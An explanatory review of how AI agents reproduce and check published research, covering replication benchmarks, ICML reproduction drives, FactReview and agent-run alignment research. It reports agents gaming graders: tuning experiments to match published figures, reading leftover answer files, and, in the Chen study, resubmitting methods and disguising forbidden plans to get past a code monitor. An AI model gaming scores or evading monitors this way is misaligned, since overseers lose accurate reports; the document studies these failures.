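The judge is consistent, but it agrees with people only slightly more often than chance. Its usual agreement with people is probably higher, because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which their two judges disagreed most. People also agreed poorly with each other, so it may often be unclear which of two attempts is better.

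In a second study, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' attempts in 29 of 41 cases. The study included only cases in which the judge had already rated Faraday much better, so, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that people prefer Faraday on average.

Training against such a judge may teach skills that are useful beyond replication. To recreate a figure in an hour, an agent has to work out what the experiment was meant to show and which parts it can leave out. In one task, a neural network had to learn to produce a regular rhythm, and training failed at first. When Faraday's coding assistant started to set the network's values by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, pushed the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a point in training where that behaviour appeared.

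Falck and colleagues chose this example from the tasks with the largest gaps between agents, so it may not be typical. They also had Claude invent 20 variations on published experiments. These variations had no original figures, and the judge preferred Faraday's work on 19 of them. Nobody has tested the judge against human opinion on invented tasks.

The training may also teach an agent to impress the judge. Faraday never sees the rubrics, but they always cover the same five questions, so an agent can still learn what earns a high score. The judge rated Faraday above its rivals on matching the figure, supporting the claim and running thorough experiments, but only equal to Claude on integrity and on implementing the paper's method faithfully. An agent that had learned partly to look convincing could show the same pattern of scores.

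Falck and colleagues think that judging a whole attempt afterwards makes cheating less attractive than a fixed numerical target does. They also tried to match Faraday by having another model rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times using the judge's feedback. This barely helped, so Faraday's advantage can't be reduced to simple instructions in a prompt.

More specifically, the scoring can penalize an agent for correctly finding that a paper is wrong. An agent that runs the experiment perfectly and finds the claim false could get 0 on the first two questions and 1 on the other three, for a total of 60%. An agent that adjusts the experiment until it produces the expected figure could get 0 for integrity and full marks elsewhere, for a total of 80%. A strict judge would take off more for the adjustments, and this situation may be rare with famous papers. But two of the five questions reward agreement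 with the paper, so an agent trained this way has a reason to match the paper's findings.

### Running the authors' own code

Reproduction is easier because the agent starts with the authors' code and data. *CORE-Bench* (2024) has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest of its three levels, the agent gets the code, the data and a short description file. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output.

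The best score at this level rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, and the benchmark's maintainers declared it solved. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues then examined the agents' logs. Of the 45 hardest tasks, 15 contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key, and 20 allowed a shortcut. In some tasks, for example, a file left over from an earlier run contained the answer, so an agent could read it without running anything. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems.

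Nadgir and colleagues fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, for a total of 39. Scores stayed high, with Claude Opus 4.6 solving all 39 with one set of tools and several versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 solving 38. Two agents had perfect scores on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Scores depended heavily on the tools around the model. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the 39 tasks with OpenAI's own coding tools and 51% with the tools that had suited Opus 4.6.

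The agents were poor at judging their own work. Across repeated runs of five models, they succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. An editor who used such an agent would therefore have to check every report for errors.

Even so, in a small randomised experiment with 20 real papers, people working with an agent finished reproductions about twice as fast as people working alone. The true gain may be larger, because a fifth of the people working alone reached the three-hour limit before finishing.

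### When the code is missing or doesn't run

CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code somebody had already run successfully, so its near-perfect scores don't show what would happen with an ordinary paper. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and grouped them by what their authors had released. For each paper, the agent has to obtain one number from the cheapest experiment that still supports the central claim. The best of the four agents they tested used DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

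| Released by the authors | Papers | Reproduced or replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 12% |

(Another agent, using Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, reached 15% on the papers without code.)

Salunkhe and colleagues put 33% of the NeurIPS papers they classified in the first group, 44% in the second and 13% in the third. Weighting the success rates by these shares gives DeepSeek's agent an overall success rate of about 30%. The rate for all NeurIPS papers is probably lower, because they left out papers with very expensive experiments.

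None of the four models is among the strongest available, which may explain much of the difference from CORE-Bench. But the agents often failed for reasons unrelated to computing power. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Stopping early was already a problem for the PaperBench agents of 2025.

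RECLAIM is stricter about cheating than Replica. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 5, traces every reported number to the run that produced it, and a number copied from the paper reduces the score to zero. Three people graded all 396 runs that started, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's F1 score was 0.82 for deciding whether an agent had reproduced the result. This is better evidence than a similar F1 on rubric leaves because it measures accuracy on the final verdict.

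### Rebuilding a sound result and exposing a wrong one

These benchmarks mainly measure whether an agent can rebuild a result that people believe to be right. Someone who wants to find wrong results could treat each failed attempt as a report of an error, and the earlier formula for precision then gives the chance that the paper is wrong. If the agent never replicates a wrong result, its recall is 100%, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound results that it fails to replicate. With 6% of papers seriously flawed, as before, this gives:

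| Sound results the agent can replicate | Chance that the paper is wrong after a failure |
|---|---|
| 12% | 7% |
| 27% | 8% |
| 41% | 10% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 86% |

The first three rows use the success rates of DeepSeek's agent in RECLAIM. At these rates, a failed attempt hardly changes the odds that a paper is sound, because the agent fails on most sound papers too. Faraday also failed on several results that Falck and colleagues are confident were sound, so they do not treat any of its failures as evidence against a paper.

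Agents tend to fail on the same papers, so trying several helps less than one might expect. On 71 of the 93 tasks in *PAPERBENCHX*, none of the ten agents fully completed the replication. Experts had built a working version of each of these experiments before the test, so an experiment can work even if all ten agents fail to fully replicate it.

An agent can also get a different number because the paper allows several readings. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, an astronomy study described by Гоменюк, analysed one dataset in 12 ways, varying which stars to include, which parts of the sky to leave out and how to correct the distances. The estimates of a spatial scale ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one of the 12 analyses matched the published value of about 2.70. The matching analysis needed a correction that the original paper had mentioned, but the agents hadn't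 recognised that it mattered.

The same example shows why a match can mislead. The study fixed all 12 analyses in advance, but an agent that knows the published number can keep trying settings until its result matches. It might replicate a wrong result as easily as a correct one. A careful grader would want to know how many versions of the analysis the agent tried and why it chose the last one.

To measure whether agents can expose wrong results, a benchmark would have to mix sound claims with claims that failed when people tested them, and reward the agent for telling them apart. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) comes closer to this than the others. It has 39 tasks based on claims from the social and behavioural sciences, each with a yes-or-no outcome and partial credit for intermediate steps. The agent has to find the new data itself, as a human replicator would. With only 39 tasks, the benchmark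 can only roughly estimate how often an agent wrongly rejects a sound claim.

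## Attempts to reproduce published papers

A benchmark such as PaperBench contains results that people believe to be right, so an agent that fails to reproduce them has usually made a mistake. When an agent can't match the numbers in an ordinary published paper, the paper may be wrong, the authors may not have released everything the experiment needs, the run may have been too small, or the agent may have made a mistake. Researchers had agents try to reproduce thousands of published papers in 2026, and it is often unclear which of these causes explains a failure.

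### SAI's test of 168 ICML papers

ICML 2026 chose 168 papers for oral presentation, about 0.7% of its submissions. In July 2026, SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an attempt to reproduce all of them. Qazinform reports that AI agents extracted the main claims from each paper, downloaded the supporting materials, reran experiments where possible, and compared the results with the published ones. Only 104 of the papers had public code, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), and SAI completed 105 reproductions.

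The median paper had only 28 to 30% of its claims reproduced, counting untested claims as failures. When SAI left out experiments that didn't run, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had, the median rose to between 42 and 50%, so untested experiments explain part of the low score but not all of it. For example, if the agent reproduces three of a paper's ten claims, gets a different answer for four and never tests the other three, the paper scores 30% by the first count and 43% by the second.

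Press accounts disagree about how many papers the headline figures cover. 机器之心 reports that 34 of the 105 papers had more than 40% of their claims reproduced and that eight had more than 80%. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same 34 and eight, but out of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Qazinform also uses 92, which is probably right. It makes little difference, since eight papers are 9% of 92 and 8% of 105. (Qazinform writes that the 34 papers had "more than two" claims reproduced, which is the same as more than 40% for papers with five to seven claims but not for those with eight or more.)

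程 also describes the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, which is too strong because a paper with three of its eight claims reproduced would be among them.

None of these accounts explains how close a number had to be to count as reproduced, or mentions anyone asking the authors about the failures. The scores also depend on how the agents divided each paper into claims. If a paper reports that its method beats a rival on four datasets and the agent reproduces only three of those wins, the paper scores 75% if each dataset counts as a separate claim and 0% if all four count as one. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the same agent divided the same papers differently from run to run, although in all 12 runs it matched every target it had set.

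The causes differ widely among SAI's examples. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the model its authors released had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. This is strong evidence of a problem, because anyone can count the parameters, though the authors may have uploaded the wrong file. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but the released code contained neither the judge nor a script to produce the table. The table could still be entirely correct. Four papers relied on models that their owners had since taken offline, so no one can rerun those experiments as published.

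Cost was another obstacle. SAI estimated from Google Cloud's public prices that fully rerunning one of these papers would cost a median of $8,900. The estimate was above $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. At the median price, rerunning all 23,918 submissions would cost about $213 million.

This kind of test can also be unfair to authors who share their work. 机器之心 points out that papers without code look beyond criticism because nobody can check them. If a conference published such scores without penalising missing code, authors who submit to it would have a reason to share less.

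### When several teams try the same paper

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran a larger and looser test with AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers. For 19 days in July and August 2026, 1,221 participants used coding agents to check accepted ICML papers and published their work in logbooks, which an automated judge then assessed. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, gives the results:

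| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| Examined | 2,226 |
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 (11%) |

The 242 conflicts, in which one team verified a claim and another rejected it, are the most useful result for judging such tests. Both teams worked from the same paper, so the difference must come from what they did. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher than 11%, because only papers that several teams tried could produce a conflict.

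Many participants had little computing power. According to ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the challenge offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 people who joined and asked for it. That is about 1/445 of SAI's median cost for a full rerun, so participants who relied on the credit had to shrink most experiments. One participant on Hugging Face concluded that a paper's claim about matching aerial and street-level images "does not reproduce at reduced scale". A smaller run may fail because the claim is false or because the method needs more training.

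A small run can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Ighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a paper's claim by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 ten mathematics problems, with two attempts at each. The model solved three, and the second attempt added none. Ighomena called the results "directionally consistent" with the paper, but with only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65%, so the result is weak evidence for the claim. Ighomena did mark the claims that required training a model as inconclusive.

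### Reproduction in the social sciences

People reproducing papers by hand also have trouble with missing materials. BITSS's *Research-grade AI* describes SCORE, a project that sampled 600 social-science papers but could attempt to reproduce only 143, mostly because it lacked data for the rest. Of those 143, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. Counting the untested papers as failures would have lowered the success rate from 74% to 18%. The 20-point gap between the approximate and precise rates also shows how much a result like SAI's could depend on the definition of "reproduced".

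The Institute for Replication, a network that rechecks published social science, tested whether AI helps researchers reproduce results. In the 2025 study, Abel Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it lead with minimal guidance. Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, but the success rate of AI-led teams was 57 percentage points lower than that of human-only teams. Human-only teams also found 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams.

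Those teams used versions of ChatGPT from 2024. The best agents have since solved nearly all of CORE-Bench, where they install and run the authors' code by themselves, so the AI-led result is weak evidence about current systems. The finding that AI-assisted teams caught fewer major errors may hold up better, because a person who lets a model handle the code may read less of it, and a better model wouldn't necessarily change that.

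Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, designed a system that keeps agents from tuning their analysis to the published numbers. One part extracts a structured description of the methods from a social-science paper. The agents that write the new code get only this description and the original data, never the paper, its code or its results. Software with fixed rules then compares the output with the published tables cell by cell. A match is stronger evidence than one from an agent that had seen the published results. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the description may have left out something in the paper.

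### FactReview

Most of these projects score a paper by the share of its claims that an agent reproduced. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, instead built a system that judges each claim separately and can leave it undecided. It gives every claim one of four labels:

- *Supported:* the evidence is sufficient.
- *Flawed:* the evidence shows an error that no reasonable explanation would remove.
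- *Questioned:* there is a specific problem that the authors might be able to explain.
- *Unverified:* there is too little evidence to decide.

The system first extracts the claims and checks the paper's writing, figures and references. Four agents then look for evidence in earlier literature, the derivations, the code and the experimental design. Another agent runs the authors' code to test claims that can't be settled any other way. It can fix software versions, file paths and launch settings in up to three rounds, but it can't change the experiment. A result counts only if the dataset, metric and model are the same as in the claim. This rule stops the agent from treating a different experiment as a failed reproduction.

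A language model decides whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and an ordinary program assigns the label by fixed rules. The program normally calls a claim supported only if at least two-thirds of the relevant checks provide sufficient evidence. When Yue and colleagues let the language model assign the label from the same evidence and rules, it approved 12.4% of the problematic claims, compared with 6.8% for the program.

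They tested the system on 300 papers, mostly in machine learning. Annotators had marked claims in each paper as sound, flawed, questionable or unverifiable. The table compares FactReview with a single call to a language model and with two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which had the same instructions and budget:

| System | Problematic claims labelled supported | Sound claims labelled supported | Problematic claims detected |
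|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 29.6% | 76.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 81.7% | 70.6% |
| FactReview | 6.8% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

FactReview approved fewer sound claims than Codex, but greater caution was not the only difference between them. When Yue and colleagues relaxed FactReview's rules so that one sufficient check was enough to approve a claim, it approved more of the sound claims than Codex (84.7%) and fewer of the problematic ones (10.4%).

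The results don't show how often FactReview's objections were correct. It withheld approval from 903 of the 4,033 sound claims. Some of these may have been false alarms, while others were only unverified.

Running code contributed less to FactReview than its design suggests. Only 28 of the 300 papers had a code repository. The agent set up the software for 19 of these, completed at least one experiment for 14, and got usable evidence for eight. Without running code, FactReview approved 8.0% of the problematic claims in the 28 papers, compared with 6.5% when it ran code. Removing the literature check had a larger effect, lowering the share of problematic claims detected across all 300 papers by 14.6 percentage points.

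FactReview's model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, and papers with at least one completed experiment cost $14.40 in total. This is far below SAI's $8,900 because FactReview runs only selected experiments and seldom trains a model from scratch.

### What FactReview did for reviewers

Ten master's and doctoral students with reviewing experience then reviewed 36 of the papers. Each paper got three reviews from different people, one without help, one with a report from Codex, and one with a report from FactReview:

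| Help | Known problems found per paper | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| Codex report | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| FactReview report | 9.4 | 24.8 |

Reviewers using FactReview found 68% more problems in 74.1% less time. Adjudicators checked each problem against a list made by annotators, without knowing what help the reviewer had. Two annotators had independently labelled 500 of the claims on which such lists were based and agreed on 82.6% of them. A third settled the disagreements.

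The list itself gives FactReview an advantage, because part of its own software proposed the claims that the annotators started from. They removed invalid claims and added missing ones, but a problem that FactReview tends to notice still had a better chance of getting onto the list. A comparison with public human reviews avoids some of this bias, and there FactReview raised 74.6% of the reviewers' specific concerns, compared with 68.3% for Codex. (Nobody checked whether those concerns were correct.)

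Counting known problems also misses any false ones that reviewers copied from a report. In a separate test, participants examined findings that FactReview had made and human reviewers had not. They accepted 84.6% of its judgements, and the rest, about one in seven, were wrong or couldn't be confirmed.

The time saving excludes the time FactReview took to write its report, but that hardly matters to a reviewer. How carefully the reviewers read is a bigger concern. The fully annotated papers contain about 122 claims each, so a reviewer who finished in 25 minutes had about 12 seconds per claim. The report puts flawed claims first, and reviewers probably concentrated on those and trusted the rest. That may be a sensible use of their time, but it means they are unlikely to notice when FactReview has wrongly labelled a claim as supported.

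### How to interpret a failed reproduction

The astronomy study described by Гоменюк separates three reasons why an agent may fail to get a published number: a mistake in the computation, a method that the paper doesn't fully specify, and a failure to see how details in the paper fit together. The method was ambiguous in 11 of the 13 *Nature* papers it examined. Together with the failures in the ICML tests, this suggests a procedure for working out what went wrong:

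1. *Confirm that the run tested the claim.* Compare the dataset, metric and model with those in the paper. If any of them differs, the result is inconclusive.
2. *Look for missing materials.* List every file, model and setting that the experiment needs, and ask the authors for whatever they didn't release.
3. *Check the budget.* If the run was smaller than the original, enlarge it in steps. A gap that shrinks as the run grows points to the budget.
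4. *Check the agent.* Have it obtain a result that is already well established with the same code. Then have another person or agent repeat the disputed run without seeing the first attempt.
5. *Look for direct evidence against the paper.* The best evidence is a contradiction in the authors' own files, because no mistake by the agent could have put it there.

In one case, FactReview tried to reproduce a paper about a system that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. It planned seven experiments, but only one ran at first. The other six could have looked like failures to reproduce the paper. After the agent fixed incompatible software and a wrong launch directory, three of the seven ran. The remaining four are untested, so they are not evidence for or against the paper.

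One completed experiment tested whether the instructions controlled the appearance of a scene. The agent asked for a "university campus" and then an "industrial district", using the same objects and random seed. Both times, the code passed the same descriptions to the part that draws the textures. The agent also found that the code picks these descriptions from a predefined list, so the problem is in the authors' code, not in the agent's run. The authors could still reply that they released the wrong version of the code.

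Another experiment measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. The paper reports 368.72, while two runs gave 392.46 and 390.18. The runs differ from each other by about 2 points and from the paper by about 23, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. FactReview found no explanation in the reference images or the evaluation settings and labelled the claim questioned. Four further checks could separate the possible causes:

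| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Generate as many scenes as the authors did | FID falls to about 369 | Budget |
| Get the authors' exact model and settings | FID falls to about 369 | Missing materials |
| Have someone else run the same code and files | FID falls to about 369 | Agent |
| Measure FID on the authors' own saved images | FID stays near 391 | Paper |

A confirmed difference may still be a matter of judgement. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers written by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The auditors reported 147 serious problems, but classed 94 of them as contested choices, on which economists may reasonably disagree, and the other 53 as defects. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". The auditors published neither their code nor their data, so other economists can't easily check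 whether he is right.

Ruling out the other causes makes a failure much more informative. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 papers are wrong. Among the sound papers, 30% fail because materials are missing, 20% because the budget is too small and 10% because the agent makes a mistake. Wrong papers have missing materials and inadequate budgets equally often, and the rest of them fail when tested. If a second attempt repeats one in five of the agent's mistakes, the numbers are:

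| Failures that remain | Sound papers | Wrong papers | Chance that the paper is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failed attempts | 564 | 60 | 10% |
| Materials complete and budget adequate | 94 | 30 | 24% |
| Second independent attempt also fails | 19 | 30 | 61% |

Nearly two in five of the papers that fail two proper reproduction attempts would still be sound, so someone should ask the authors before calling a result wrong. The procedure also leaves half of the wrong papers untested, because agents would need the authors to release missing materials or someone to pay for larger runs.

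## Case studies of checking AI-produced research

In most of the tests so far, people wrote the papers and models checked them. When a model also does the research, the author and the checker may miss the same errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of papers contain a serious error. If an independent checker misses a fifth of those errors, 4% of papers still contain one after checking. If the model that wrote the papers also checks them, and misses four-fifths of its own errors, 16% still do. Gehrunger has a similar worry about AI-written proofs.

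A case study is too small to measure such rates, but it can show which errors survived and why, because it can follow a project from the first idea to the final verdict, including the AI reviewer's objections and how the researching agent responded to them.

### Agents on two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training. The two papers' authors, who had spent months on these questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

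One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other, from a University of Toronto team, was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was given before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, rented GPUs and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result in their papers. People helped only by fixing a bug in the agent software, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

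The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tabular data 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. In the tabular data paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal exists there. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

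### What the AI reviewers had already objected to

The agents had received many of these criticisms before they finished. Each could send drafts to a separate agent that saw only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The separate agent never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews overlap with the experts' objections:

| Expert's objection | AI reviewer's objection |
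|---|---|
| The personality traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| One measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| A few failed signals don't show that none would work | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish that there is no advantage |
| The paper makes no original positive contribution | The methods are off the shelf and largely confirm what people already believed |

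These errors survived even though the AI reviewer had found them. It listed the most damaging objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed better data or a new approach. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviewers had been much harsher.

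The AI reviewer was also too lenient, usually returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, because both papers were poor. They could test this by checking whether the same AI reviewer rates the original authors' papers higher.

The agents were better at catching factual mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in the logs where a subagent invented or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check the work it delegated to subagents, and it caught all five. In the project on tabular data, a replication seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. An agent can catch mistakes like these by comparing a claim with its own files, but it can't use those files to determine whether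 an experiment was worth running.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tools to see whether the model or tools explained the failure. This agent found a dataset with a real shift, while the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But its experiments were again too small, it made no new contribution, and its AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The Opus agents had made the opposite mistake and left more than half of the money unspent.

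The experiment covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the experiment. But bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the AI reviewer raised the same objections and had no paper of its own to defend. The results may apply less to newer models, which have since overtaken the two tested.

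### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Opus 4.8 did much better when the task came with a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used it to run automated alignment researchers, agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of another model. They chose ten kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
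|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its training |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
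| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour per method, and every method had to go through the same steps:

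1. *Written plan.* Before training, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method and data, without results. The system then locked this paper so that the agent couldn't invent a new rationale once it knew the score.
2. *Code approval.* A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the plan. Any later edit required a new approval.
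3. *Separate evaluation.* A separate evaluator tested the trained model and refused to score unapproved methods. The agents never saw the test questions. They also didn't know that one further benchmark existed, and the operating system blocked access to its data.
4. *Shared results.* The scores and code went to a forum and a leaderboard, where the other agents could examine and extend them.

The evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

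share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmarks. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

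For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted in Petri, a tool for provoking bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so the Petri results are better evidence than the benchmark scores that the gains were real.

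The agents sometimes cheated despite these checks. After the runs, another monitor read the logs of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get past the code monitor. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none was the final method for any failure.

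The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitor that confirmed these cases ran on the same model as the agents and may have missed others. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents made little effort to avoid detection. An agent that optimized harder for a high score might tamper with the scoring itself.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose training methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model calls, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

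But the agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. For three of the seven failures, every human idea either failed to score above zero or damaged the model's other abilities. A researcher who saw such a result would probably change the method and run it again.

The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods truly closed 20% of the gap, and random variation had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best one would score about 28%. Because of these problems, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

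In another test, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The starting point may not matter much if an agent can try 150 methods and see a score for each.

### Why the score mattered

The automated alignment researchers succeeded when working on failures that other people already knew how to measure. Kirgis's agents ran on the same model but had no score to measure their progress toward answering their question. Their closest substitute was an AI review, which they could satisfy partly by adding a caveat. The studies also differ in other ways, such as the tools and the number of attempts, so the lack of a score may not explain the whole difference in results.

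Chen and colleagues describe the same limit. If a failure is new or very rare, there may be no benchmark for it, so the agents have no score to improve. Even one benchmark may not be enough, because methods the agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise. Someone first has to understand a failure well enough to test for it in several ways.

In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to avoid all ten failures. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive, but Petri provided both the score the agent tried to improve and the final result, so there was no independent test like the one in the main experiments. The score also covers only the ten failures, and a developer has to worry about many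 others. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to measurable failures and cite an argument that errors in harder alignment research could go undetected.

### Algorithmist and its panel of reviewers

No score measures how close a mathematical proof is to being correct. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, a system that designs algorithms, proves that they work and writes the code. Several AI reviewers with different instructions then criticise the result. They examine the proof, the code, the novelty of the work and whether it answers the original question, and one looks for unusual cases that would break it.

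Another agent combines their reports, picks out the most serious objections and decides whether the work needs revision. Kirgis's agents had no such step and treated major and minor criticisms alike. Algorithmist also assigns different roles to GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which may reduce the chance that the author and all the reviewers overlook the same errors.

Its most convincing discovery was an error in a 2020 paper on how to publish a list of items, such as words, that appear in many users' private data, without revealing whether any one person's data was included. The paper's algorithm gives each item a total weight, adds random noise, and publishes the items whose totals exceed a threshold. The amount of noise depends on how far one person can move the totals. For example, if one person changes each of two totals by 0.8, the distance is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13.

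The 2020 paper claimed to prove that nobody could change the totals by more than 1 under one way of assigning the weights. Algorithmist found a counterexample with three items. The noise is therefore too small to guarantee the promised privacy, and a test also showed that the code failed to meet the guarantee.

Algorithmist also ruled out the shortcut of lowering the threshold for items that appear in the private data being analysed. It showed that removing one person's data could then change the probability of a particular output by a factor of more than 651. With the same threshold for every item, the factor was at most 1.2.

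Kulkarni reports that a single attempt didn't reliably find subtle flaws like these and the final results took more than ten rounds of review. This supports repeated review, but as with PAT, the extra computation may explain some of the benefit.

It is harder to say what the reviewers missed, because there is no complete list of errors to compare their reports with. Kulkarni, who built the system, also checked its experimental results and believes the approach is correct, but warns that the exact improvements depend on details of the code and on chance. One of the system's theorems, about grouping data into clusters, may follow from work published in 2023. If so, the reviewer responsible for novelty missed the connection. Kulkarni says the AI reviewers make the proofs more rigorous but can't guarantee that they are correct.

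### What a formal proof does and does not confirm

A formal proof can provide a guarantee that a panel of reviewers can't. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. But the computer only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to decide whether that statement matches the paper's claim.

Suppose a paper claims that there is always a larger prime number, however far one counts. In Lean, the statement could look like this:

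`theorem primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

It means that for every whole number n, there is a number p that is larger than n *and* prime. Now suppose the author types the symbol for "or" by mistake:

`theorem primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∨ Nat.Prime p`

The number n + 1 is always larger than n, so it satisfies this statement whether or not it is prime. Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof of it, but the proof shows nothing about primes.

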